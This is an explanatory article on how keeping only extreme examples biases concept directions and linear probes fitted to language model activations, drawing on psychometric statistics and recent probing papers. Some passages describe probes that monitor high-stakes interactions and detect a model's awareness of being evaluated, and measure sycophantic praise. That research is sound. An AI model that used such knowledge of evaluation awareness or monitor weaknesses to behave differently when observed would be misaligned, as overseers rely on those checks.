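# How extreme-group sampling distorts concept directions found in language model activations

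## What are concept directions and extreme groups?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space that researchers use to measure or change how strongly a concept, such as flattery or truthfulness, is present. Researchers usually find one by collecting examples that show a lot of the concept and examples that show little of it, then comparing the numbers the model computes on the two sets. Many concepts come in degrees, so researchers often keep examples from the top and bottom of the range and drop everything between. Psychologists have used this design, now known as extreme groups, on people since at least 1900, and they have a fairly clear account of what it distorts. Its effects on language model research are much less well understood. No published study seems to vary the cutoff systematically on real activations, so the argument that the design distorts concept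 directions relies on derivations, evidence from other fields and partial results from 2025 and 2026.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates that list layer by layer. An activation, written h, is the list at one chosen layer and token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. To get one point per reply, researchers commonly take the activation at a fixed token or average the activations over all the reply's tokens.

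A direction is a vector w in the same space. The dot product z = w·h, called the projection, reduces the activation's 4,096 numbers to one that measures how far the activation lies along w. If w is a good concept direction for flattery, flattering replies should have larger projections than plain ones. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) gives the usual formal expectation that the projection should rise monotonically with the presence of the property. Braun treats this as one of several properties of increasing strength. At the weak end, the projection only correlates with the concept in some contexts. A stronger property is that distance along the direction encodes the strength of the concept, so that a reply with twice the projection shows clearly more of it. A direction with only the weak property can separate heavy flattery from none but rank the replies in between badly.

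The idea that models represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week, rule out the strong version. The weak version is hard to falsify, and the survey's main argument is that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the concept and evaluation dataset. Two of its examples show how much these choices matter. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. GloVe, an older set of word vectors,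 solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Leaving out the middle of a score distribution is also a choice of dataset, though researchers seldom discuss it as one.

Researchers also use directions to intervene on a model as it generates text. They replace the activation h with h + αw, where α sets the strength of the intervention. A direction used this way is called a steering vector.

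### Three estimators

Suppose a researcher has a high group and a low group of examples, with mean activations μ₁ and μ₀. The simplest estimator is the difference in means:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Computing the difference-in-means vector takes only two averages. When the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, of all constant shifts, adding this vector to every low activation minimizes the average squared distance to its high partner. This follows because a mean always minimizes squared error. The result concerns moving one group onto the other, which is a different task from telling the groups apart.

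For telling them apart, the classical tool is the covariance-adjusted difference, or linear discriminant analysis (LDA):

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the pooled within-group covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, suppose the group means differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, and the standard deviation within groups is 1 on the first coordinate and 2 on the second. The difference in means is (1, 1), while LDA gives (1, 0.25), which points 31 degrees away. The group means are 0.89 standard deviations apart along the difference in means and 1.12 apart along the LDA direction. LDA therefore separates the groups better, but (1, 1) is the displacement between their means.

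LDA uses the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, but if activations have 4,096 dimensions, a Σ estimated from fewer than about 4,096 examples has no inverse. Braun computed each steering vector from 250 pairs. To use LDA with samples of that size, a researcher has to regularize Σ or first reduce the number of dimensions.

Logistic regression is the most common linear probe, meaning a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to read a label or score from activations. It models the probability that an example belongs to the high group:

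P(high | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Logistic regression is fitted by choosing the w and b that make the observed labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on the length of w. The formula contains no covariance matrix, but the result agrees with LDA if the activations in each group follow a normal distribution and both groups share the covariance Σ. In the log of the ratio of the two densities, the terms quadratic in h then cancel, leaving a linear function of h with weights Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), as the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives. Logistic regression keeps this linear form without the distributional assumption, as *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) notes when comparing the two methods.

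*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, explains why the choice of estimator matters for interpretation. Suppose a model represents truth and another feature along directions that are not perpendicular, and the two vary independently in the data. The difference in means recovers the truth direction, while logistic regression tilts away from it to reduce interference from the other feature. When a flat boundary can separate the groups perfectly, which is easy in thousands of dimensions, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the few examples nearest to it. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether shifting activations along each direction made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference in means outperformed the alternatives in seven of eight conditions, although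 all the probes classified about equally well. The experiments cover only simple factual statements and one family of models (LLaMA-2), so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other concepts. They are still good evidence that classification accuracy is a poor guide to whether a direction plays a causal role in the model.

All three estimators, as described, use only the labels "high" and "low", but a linear probe can use the graded score directly. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a score on each of five traits. They recorded the model's activations as it answered other questions in character and averaged the activations of characters with the same score. They then fitted a least-squares regression of score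 on activation, keeping the characters with middling scores in the data.

### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe assigns to the correct group. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher probe score than a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. The correlation r ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Cohen's d is the gap between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Braun reports essentially the same quantity and calls it the discriminability index d′.

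*Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) classes the correlation r and Cohen's d as standardized effect sizes. Such measures depend on the spread of the sample, whereas an unstandardized measure, such as a regression slope, stays in the raw units of the variables. The paper defines reliability as true variance divided by observed variance, the share of a score's variance that is not measurement error.

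### Ways to cut a scale

For example, on a flattery scale from 0 to 100, reply A might score 20, reply B 47, reply C 53 and reply D 80.

A median split cuts the scale in the middle and keeps all four, labelling A and B "low" and C and D "high". It puts B and C in opposite groups although they are only six points apart, and treats A and B as the same although they are 27 points apart. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues use a similar picture of four people in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* to show how much information the split discards.

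In extreme-group sampling, the researcher looks at the scores and then records activations for A and D only. In post hoc subgrouping, the researcher records activations for all four and then deletes B and C. The final dataset is the same, but *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) still distinguishes the two methods because deleting data after collecting it saves no resources. They also need different comparisons: 1,000 replies sampled from the extremes should be compared with 1,000 replies from the whole range, whereas a post hoc subgroup of 1,000 should be compared with everything the researcher had before deleting. Recording an activation takes little compute once a reply exists and has a score, so much work on language models is probably closer to post hoc subgrouping.

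Full-range sampling keeps replies from the whole distribution, including B and C. The cutoff p is the share of examples the researcher keeps in each tail, so p = 0.25 means keeping the top and bottom quarters.

Dropping the middle scores and reducing the remaining scores to two labels are separate decisions. After the middle is dropped, a regression could still use numerical values such as 20 and 80, or distinguish an 80 from a 95. The difference in means and logistic regression use only the two labels, so they treat all scores within a group the same.

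Probing reverses the direction of prediction typically used in psychological studies, which affects how far the results of those studies transfer. Psychologists typically select people on one variable and use it to predict another. In Preacher's example, a researcher picks people with very high or very low depression scores and uses depression to predict drinking. With a probe, the researcher selects replies on the flattery score and then predicts that same score from the activations.

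### A running example

Suppose a model has written 10,000 replies, and a judge model (a language model that assigns behavioural scores) rates each one from 0 to 100 for flattery. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a similar judge prompt for sycophancy, with a single score from 0 if the trait is absent to 100 if it is strongly present. Assume the scores are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 15. The standardized score s is the raw score minus 50, divided by 15, so a reply with a score of 65 has s = 1. We choose a candidate direction in advance, project each reply's activations onto it, and rescale the projection z to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We also assume that z and s are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5.

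A correlation of 0.5 means the score accounts for a quarter of the variance in the projection. Replies with a score of 65 have an average projection of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so about 28% of them project below the overall mean. If the researcher keeps all 10,000 replies, labels them by a median split and classifies them by the sign of z, the accuracy is 67%, the AUROC is 0.73 and Cohen's d is 0.87. These figures follow from the normal model alone and are the full-range baseline for comparisons with extreme groups.

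Flattery is a reasonable choice of concept. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) added praise to some answers and not others, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. This direction separated the two groups from about the eighth layer of Qwen3-30B onward. It was nearly perpendicular to the directions for agreeing with the user, and steering along it changed the amount of praise with little effect on agreement. But each answer either contained praise or didn't, so the experiment does not establish that the projection measures how flattering an answer is.

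The normal distribution is a simplification, since real scores would probably cluster near zero with a long upper tail. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, found excessive praise in only 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A "bottom quarter" might therefore consist largely of ties. Judge models are also noisy. GPT-5.4 as a generic judge reached an AUROC of only 0.700 against human labels, compared with 0.919 for a measure that accounts for how much praise the user's contribution deserved. The human labels are somewhat unreliable too, as two experienced schoolteachers who labelled responses independently reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.58.

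Now suppose the researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters, with scores above about 60 and below about 40, and drops the other 5,000 replies. A probe's accuracy on the remaining replies may overstate how well it would do on the full 10,000. A direction estimated from the two tails may also point a different way from one estimated from the whole range. And the two distant groups may not reveal whether flattery increases smoothly along a line, follows a curve, or switches on abruptly somewhere in the middle.

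## Which contrastive datasets keep only the extremes?

Several recent papers build concept directions from datasets with no intermediate examples. Researchers make these datasets in three ways. In selection, they score existing examples and keep those above a high threshold or below a low one. In filtering, they generate examples of both kinds, score them, and discard those with middling or uncertain scores. In elicitation, they use opposed prompts or answers to produce the two extremes and never create intermediate examples. A probe could later be tested on the examples discarded during selection or filtering, but elicitation produces no such examples.

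### Selection from a scored pool

Sentiment researchers dropped the middle of rating scales long before most work on language model activations. The IMDB dataset of 2011 has 50,000 labelled film reviews. Those with 4 stars or fewer out of 10 count as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, and no labelled review has 5 or 6 stars. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank of 2013 sorts sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and its two-class version drops the neutral ones. Both cuts are mild because they keep moderate examples, such as IMDB's 7-star reviews.

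More recent work on activations often discards more of the data. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction for the doubt a model expresses in words, where "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" counts as more uncertain than "Bournemouth". They sampled several answers to each question, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score the doubt in each answer, and averaged the scores. They then ranked the questions, kept the top N and bottom N, and took the difference in means of the activations at each question's last token. Adding this vector made the answers of all three models they tested more hesitant, and subtracting it made them less hesitant, which is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour.

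The paper's evidence that the concept is linear is weaker. Ji and colleagues plot the two groups along the two directions in which the activations vary most, and treat the clear gap between the clusters as a strong indication of a linear direction. But the plot includes only the selected questions, so a gap could appear even if the activations for all the questions formed one continuous cloud.

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, used token counts instead of a judge model to select examples for a reasoning-length direction. They collected responses to 1,000 grade-school maths problems and took the difference in means between those with over 1,000 tokens of reasoning and those with under 100, leaving out everything in between. Because these thresholds are fixed lengths, the cutoff p depends on how long the model usually reasons, and the two groups can be very different sizes. Ranking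 questions and taking the top and bottom N, as Ji and colleagues did, fixes the group sizes, but the thresholds then vary between datasets.

The score can also measure how well a model recalls facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They "discard any in-between", meaning entities with exactly one correct attribute. They then split the remaining entities into training, validation and test sets, so the test set has no in-between entities either.

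Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders rather than any of the three estimators described earlier. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that were active much more often on known entities than on unknown ones. Dropping the middle examples can therefore affect which existing feature a researcher picks, as well as the angle of a newly fitted direction.

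### The high-stakes dataset

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) describe a filtered dataset in unusual detail in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They wanted a low-compute monitor that would use Llama-3.3-70B's activations to flag interactions that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on the same topic and with the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students either discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea or lose interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send to a language model, in various tones, lengths, languages and styles.

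The steps so far are elicitation, because GPT-4o generated each message to be either high-stakes or low-stakes. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of every message and its own confidence in that rating, each from 1 to 10. The researchers filtered out messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, and labelled scores of 1 to 3 as low-stakes and 8 to 10 as high-stakes. They separately removed messages dominated by words that gave the label away, such as "minor" or "trivial".

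The paper includes two of the messages it classes as ambiguous. One, from a high-stakes situation, is a general argument for admitting an error to protect integrity. The other, from a low-stakes situation, describes journalists carefully checking a story about organic farming. A deployed monitor would probably encounter many messages like these and would have to score them.

McKenzie and colleagues then applied the same kind of filter to their evaluation data. GPT-4o rated samples from six existing datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers discarded ambiguous and low-confidence cases and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. The main text again gives a confidence threshold of 8, but an appendix gives 6. The resulting test sets range from 86 to 2,984 examples.

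Scores of 4 to 7 take up 40% of the rating scale, but the share of examples with those scores depends on the distribution. In the running example, the equivalent filter would drop replies with flattery scores between 30 and 70. This would discard 82% of the replies and leave about 9% in each tail, compared with 25% when keeping the top and bottom quarters. The filter probably removed a far smaller share of the synthetic training messages, since GPT-4o wrote them to be high or low. It may well have removed a larger share of the six external datasets, which weren't designed around two extremes.

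The probe that performed best on the development data scores each token along one learned direction and averages these scores with weights that depend on a second learned direction. Its mean AUROC was 0.916 across the six test sets, compared with over 0.99 on synthetic test messages. The paper reports that, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes interactions, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language model monitor detected 55%.

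These results measure how well the probe separates scores of 1–3 from scores of 8–10. Balancing the classes at random doesn't systematically change the AUROC, but leaving out the middle probably raises it. The 1% false positive rate likewise covers only clear low-stakes interactions, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag an interaction with a score of 5.

The paper lists as a limitation that "probe performance decreases on conceptually ambiguous datasets", and links this to lower agreement between human annotators. To check GPT-4o's labels, members of the team rated 20 examples from each evaluation dataset, with two people per example. After ratings were converted to high or low, the two raters agreed on 78% of examples overall, and individual ratings agreed with GPT-4o's on 87%. On Aya Redteaming, a set of harmful prompts that often depend on cultural knowledge, these figures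 fell to 58% and 75%. The probes' AUROC was 0.90 on that dataset and 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF, a set of conversations on which the two raters agreed 80% of the time.

The pattern isn't very consistent, though. On the mental health posts, human ratings matched GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time, yet the probes did worse than nearly all of the language model monitors. With only six datasets and 20 rated examples from each, the evidence for a link between ambiguity and probe performance is suggestive at best. Agreement was low on Aya Redteaming even though the examples came from an evaluation set that the researchers had already filtered, so removing the cases that one judge model finds ambiguous evidently leaves some that people still disagree about.

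### Filters based on agreement or belief

Some filters use agreement between judges instead of a position on a scale, and they vary widely in how much they remove. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, used panels of three judges and excluded responses from probe training and evaluation when the judges did not agree sufficiently. Three models each produced 2,560 validation responses, of which 0, 1 and 19 were left unlabeled. The filter therefore removed less than 1% of each model's validation responses, so any distortion from it is likely to be small.

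*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) has a much stricter rule, keeping a pair of passages only if all the contributing models agreed on the label. Its dataset covers 17 concepts and draws on 14 models from five AI companies, about 12 of which contribute to a typical topic. The models wrote each pair on the same topic, with one passage that strongly expresses the concept and one that lacks it. The instructions already excluded passages that express the concept faintly, and requiring unanimity would tend to remove any that the models wrote anyway.

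Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, filtered examples by what the model appears to believe. They argue that a probe should detect a property of the model, such as dishonesty, and that its measured performance shouldn't depend on whether the model has its facts right. In one experiment, they trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b. To filter the emails, they asked the model whether each one was spam and subtracted its logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes" (a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token). They kept spam emails if the difference was above 0 and legitimate emails if it was below 0.

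This rule removes emails that the model gets wrong but keeps correctly classified ones in the middle, such as a spam email with a difference of 0.01. Tyagi and Heimersheim call the threshold permissive for this reason, and plan to try requiring the absolute difference to exceed some positive δ, to get "a cleaner dataset of the model's confident beliefs". That would be extreme-group sampling in the full sense, with two thresholds and a gap between them.

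Even the permissive rule probably thins out the middle somewhat, because a model is more likely to be wrong about borderline cases. For a rough idea of the size of the effect in the running example, suppose a researcher keeps a reply only if a second score, representing the model's belief, falls on the same side of its average as the flattery score does. If the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, this would remove half of the replies with average flattery, 28% of those one standard deviation from the average and 12% of those two standard deviations away. A higher correlation would remove fewer replies away from the average.

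### Elicitation of two poles

Elicited datasets often have no graded score. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction for whether a model is in a test or in real use. In one of their contrastive pairs, the model is asked whether it is aware of being evaluated and given two options, A for yes and B for no. The two copies of the text differ only in whether they end with A or B. The direction is the difference between the mean activations at the two answers, and the pair has no option for "possibly".

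Nguyen and colleagues later averaged the projection over whole prompts from existing safety tests and classified each prompt with a single threshold. The probe classified every prompt in an insider trading dataset as a test, but only 37% of the prompts in the AI Liar dataset. They suggest that the AI Liar prompts may resemble real situations more closely. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the projection tracks how realistic a prompt is, which a pair of opposite answers can't establish.

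Researchers studying personality traits often use opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. For the trait "consistent", *PERSONA* (2026) has one prompt that asks for traditional and established methods and tells the model to avoid innovative ideas, and another that asks for innovative methods and tells it to avoid traditional ones. The model's ordinary answer to a question about business strategy would probably mix the two, and neither prompt is likely to produce it. The same pipeline includes a scoring rubric from 0 to 100, so a graded scale is available even though the prompts target only its ends.

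Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) combined elicitation with a filter in *The Assistant Axis*. They instructed three models to play 275 characters and collected 1,200 responses per character, using five system prompts and 240 questions. A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes) and none. They then computed a direction for how much a model is acting as its usual assistant self by subtracting the average activation for fully played characters from the average for default behaviour. Partial role-play, the natural middle of this scale, is left out of that calculation.

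Lu and colleagues did include the partial role-play when they used principal component analysis to find the main axis of variation across all the characters. They then compared that axis with their difference in means. The cosine similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the two directions are less than 45 degrees apart and clearly related. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropping the partial role-play, because the two directions also come from different methods.

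### Reasons for dropping the middle

Most of the reasons researchers give for keeping only the extremes concern label quality. McKenzie and colleagues filtered "to ensure unambiguous labels" and to maintain "clarity", and Tyagi and Heimersheim hope that a stricter threshold will give cleaner data. Ferrando and colleagues aim only for "a reasonable differentiation between entities", and accept that some of their labels may be wrong because a model can guess an attribute correctly. These reasons hold only if extreme examples have fewer labelling errors, which has to be tested.

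A second reason to keep only the extremes is that they give a stronger signal. Lu and colleagues removed responses that "did not sufficiently express the target role", on the view that a response without the character can't contribute to a vector for it. This is a good reason to exclude failed role-play, but it is less clear why partial cases should be left out when the direction is supposed to measure degrees of role-play.

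A standard reason for using extreme groups in psychology is that testing each additional person takes time and money. None of these explanations includes that reason, and it would only weakly justify most of the filters above. GPT-4o had already written and rated the high-stakes messages before the researchers discarded any, so discarding them could save very little.

Keeping the middle is also practical at scale. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) scored each response from 0 to 1 with a classifier and split the responses at 0.5, so it kept responses scoring 0.49 and 0.51 but gave them opposite labels. *AdaptiveK* (2025) used no cutoff. GPT-4.1-mini rated the complexity of 250,000 training texts from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and a linear probe learned to predict the rating from the activation at the last token. Like the personality regressions of Frising and Balcells,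 this approach needs a graded score for every example, but anyone who selects or filters examples by a graded score already has those scores.

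## What does sampling the extremes gain?

Sampling the extremes gives a more precise answer from a fixed number of cases. It suits studies in which the first measurement is easy to take and the second is difficult. Fowler, in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, describes a two-stage procedure in which researchers take the easy measurement on a large pool of people, then take the difficult one only on those with the highest and lowest scores. In language model research, the first measurement would be the behavioural score and the second the activation, so whether the design is worth using depends largely on which of the two is harder to obtain.

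### History

In 1900 the French psychologist Alfred Binet picked the 5 most intelligent and 6 least intelligent children from a class of 32 and compared them on tests such as reaction time and memory for digits. The statistical theory came later, from educational testing. In 1939 T. L. Kelley worked out that test developers should compare the top and bottom 27% of scorers when checking whether a question is good. Preacher and colleagues trace this figure to a derivation he made in 1928. Other statisticians of the period wanted to cut the cost of collecting data or to simplify fitting a line.

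Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups to test for the presence of a relationship*, studied the design's statistical power, the probability that a study detects a relationship that exists. He found that a t test, which checks whether two group means differ by more than chance would explain, has the most power when each group contains 25–27% of the pool. This test often had more power than a correlation computed on a random sample, unless the researcher could take the second measurement on more than about 80% of the pool.

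The t test ignores score differences within each group. *The use of extreme groups in assessing relationships* (Alf and Abrahams, 1975) shows how to use those differences, and its method has more power than either of the approaches Feldt compared. *Relative costs and statistical power in the extreme groups approach* (Abrahams and Alf, 1978) gives procedures for dividing a fixed budget between the two stages of measurement.

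### Why extreme cases are worth more

Suppose one coordinate of the activation, y, depends on the standardized score s as y = a + bs + error, and the error has the same standard deviation σ at every score. With n replies, the estimated slope b has variance

σ² / (n × variance of s)

The number of replies and the variance of their scores appear only as a product. Doubling the variance of the scores therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of cases, as the psychologist Gary McClelland points out in *Dichot Not*.

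Now suppose the researcher keeps a share p in each tail of a normal distribution. Let x be the cut point in standard deviations and h the height of the normal density there. In the upper tail, the mean of s² is (p + xh)/p, and the lower tail mirrors it. The kept scores have a mean of zero, so their variance is

1 + xh/p

For the outer quarters, x is 0.67 and h is 0.32, which gives a variance of 1.86. So 1,000 replies from the outer quarters estimate the slope as precisely as 1,860 replies from the whole range. For the outer tenths, the variance is 3.25, so 1,000 replies match 3,250 from the whole range.

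The gain in power can be large when the relationship is weak. Suppose a coordinate has a correlation of 0.1 with the flattery score, and the researcher has 1,000 scored replies but can record activations for only 500. At the usual 5% significance level, a random 500 would give about 61% power, and the 500 with the most extreme scores would give about 86%. Recording all 1,000 would give about 89%.

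A genetics simulation in *Assessing gene-environment interaction effects of FTO, MC4R and lifestyle factors on obesity* (Bjørnland, Langaas and colleagues, 2017) shows the same pattern. The researchers could genotype about half the participants in a Norwegian health survey, so they chose people in the top and bottom quarters for waist-hip ratio, plus anyone with a very high body mass index. To check this design, they simulated a genetic variable for the women aged 20 to 40 and tested whether its effect depended on lifestyle. The test's power was 84% with everyone genotyped, 80% with only the outer quarters and 56% with a random sample.

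### The 27 percent rule

Kelley's rule applies to a simpler analysis, which ignores the scores once the groups exist and compares their means. Suppose a researcher starts with N scored replies and keeps pN in each tail. The average standardized score is h/p in the upper group and −h/p in the lower one, so the expected gap between the groups' mean activations is 2bh/p. Dividing the observed gap by 2h/p gives an estimate of the slope, with variance

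σ²p / (2Nh²)

Regression on all N replies has variance σ²/N. Dividing this by the variance above gives the efficiency of the difference in means:

efficiency = 2h²/p = 2p(h/p)²

Here 2p is the share of replies that remain, and (h/p)² grows as the groups move apart. A stricter cutoff helps by separating the groups further but hurts by leaving fewer replies. Setting the derivative to zero gives h/p = 2x, so the best cutoff is where the average score in the tail is twice as far from the mean as the cutoff is. For a normal distribution, this happens at p = 0.27. In the running example, the researcher would keep replies that score above about 59 or below about 41.

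The table gives the results for several cutoffs. The last two columns show precision relative to regression on all N replies.

| Share kept in each tail (p) | Value of each kept reply, relative to a random one | Regression on the kept scores | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (median split) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 0.27 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 1.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
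| 0.10 | 3.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 4.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The figure of 0.81 also explains Feldt's threshold of about 80%. Comparing the outer quarters is about as informative as correlating scores and measurements on a random 81% of the pool, so the correlation is more informative only if the researcher can measure more of the pool than that.

Gelman and Park's *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* reports the same calculation and also applies it to other distributions. For a uniform distribution, the best share in each tail is 33%, as Cureton had already derived, and the efficiency is 89%. For the long-tailed Laplace distribution, the best share is 18% and the efficiency is 74%. Real flattery scores probably have a long upper tail, so the figures for the normal distribution may be somewhat optimistic for them.

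Fowler's simulations put the best share below 25% for the uniform distribution and close to the usual value for every other shape. The disagreement matters little in practice because efficiency changes slowly near its peak. With normal scores, efficiency stays above 0.78 for any p between 0.20 and 0.33.

Fowler also describes a 1954 study of an anxiety scale that shows the danger of trying several cutoffs. The researcher compared clinical ratings for the top and bottom 27% of 93 people and found no significant difference (p = 0.083). Comparing the top and bottom 13% gave p = 0.001, with fewer than half as many people. Fowler suggests that the skewed scores may be responsible. But in his simulations, skew hardly changed the best cutoff, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

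In *Gary McClelland agrees with me* (Gelman, 2015), McClelland objects that the efficiency figures hold only when the correlation is zero, because grouping changes the residual variance. This seems right for a t test, which counts score differences within each group as noise. With the running example's correlation of 0.5, this extra noise lowers the efficiency for the outer quarters from 0.81 to 0.75.

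The objection matters less for a concept direction. If activations move along a straight line as flattery rises, score differences within a group also move them along that line. This adds noise to the length of the difference in means but not to its angle. Under this model, the 0.81 should therefore still describe how precisely we can estimate the angle from the outer quarters.

### Expensive second measurements

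Extreme-group sampling was made for studies with costs like those of brain imaging. Researchers can test behaviour cheaply, but *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* puts the price of MRI at about US$1,000 per hour.

de Haas (2018), in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, makes the case for prescreening, which means testing many people's behaviour and scanning only the extremes. He simulated studies of a behaviour that has a correlation of 0.3 with a brain measure. Scanning 30 people chosen from the ends of a group of 180 gave over 85% power, about the same as scanning 100 people at random. The formula above agrees: with 15 people from each end of 180, the variance factor is about 3.5, so 30 scans are worth about 106. In the simulations, prescreening did not raise the rate of false positives when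 the true correlation was zero.

De Haas then compared the cost of the two options for a lab in Germany. Adding behavioural tests of 150 more people to a study with 30 scans would cost €1,200, while testing and scanning 70 more people would cost €22,680. Prescreening gives a similar gain in power for about 5% of the cost.

He accepts that the design inflates estimates of effect size, and recommends it for detecting a correlation rather than measuring its strength. He also says prescreening isn't worthwhile when recruitment is the main expense, as with some rare populations, or when the behavioural test takes tens of thousands of trials.

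He also concedes that prescreened data are hard to reuse for unrelated questions. This would be a drawback in activation research, where one set of 10,000 replies could supply directions for flattery, hedging and many other concepts. If a researcher keeps only the replies with extreme flattery scores, those replies may be unrepresentative for the other concepts.

Evidence from real scans also supports spreading out the sample. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, treated about 29,000 UK Biobank scans as a population and drew samples with different age distributions. An 80% chance of replicating the association between age and grey matter volume required about 200 people when most were near the middle of the age range, but fewer than 100 when the sample favoured the youngest and oldest. The latter sample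 over-represented the extremes without excluding the middle, so a researcher can get much of the benefit and still have some intermediate cases to examine.

### Cheap activations

In activation research, labelling text usually takes more effort than collecting activations. If the model being studied wrote the text, it has already computed the activations, so McKenzie and colleagues treat them as needing no extra computation. Otherwise the researcher has to run the model over the text, which is quick. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that extracting activations for up to 500 examples and fitting a linear probe takes less than a minute on a single GPU.

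Scores usually cost more because a judge model has to read every reply along with the scoring instructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls running a language model on every user request expensive, and reports probes that cost over 10,000 times less. That comparison is between deployed monitors, but scoring a dataset requires the same sort of language model calls. Human labels are probably even more expensive. *KA2L* (2026), which uses a model's hidden states to choose which questions experts should annotate, describes 25 GPU-hours of computation as a minimal cost compared with the annotation.

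For the same money, sampling the extremes can beat full-range regression only if recording an activation costs enough relative to scoring a reply. Let r be the cost of recording one activation divided by the cost of scoring one reply. Scoring N replies and recording activations for only the outer quarters costs as much as N(1 + 0.5r) scores, while recording activations for all N replies brings the total to N(1 + r). Suppose the researcher spends any savings on scoring more replies. Given the efficiencies in the table, regression on the outer quarters then beats full-range regression only if r is above about 0.17, and the difference in means beats it only if r is above about 0.62.

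Most of the datasets with a discarded middle therefore seem to result from post hoc subgrouping. Alf and Abrahams proved that deleting cases from a full sample can't increase power, provided the scatter around the line is the same at every score. In the slope formula, each reply adds its squared standardized score to the total information, so deleting one can only reduce the total. Preacher concludes that post hoc subgrouping has the disadvantages of extreme groups without their advantages.

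Dropping the middle loses little information at mild cutoffs, though. The middle half of a normal distribution has only 7% of the information about a straight-line slope, because its scores are close to the mean. Reducing the remaining scores to "high" and "low" loses another 12 percentage points. So for the common combination of outer quarters and a difference in means, ignoring the numerical scores reduces precision more than dropping the middle does.

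Dropping the middle helps a researcher who is committed to using a difference in means, because it raises the efficiency from 0.64 for a median split to 0.81. Regression gives each reply the ideal weight, which is proportional to the distance of its score from the average. A median split gives a reply that scores 51 the same weight as one that scores 95, so replies that carry very little information about the slope add a lot of noise. Giving the middle replies zero weight is closer to the ideal. However, a researcher who has the scores can use the regression weights, and then the middle replies do no harm.

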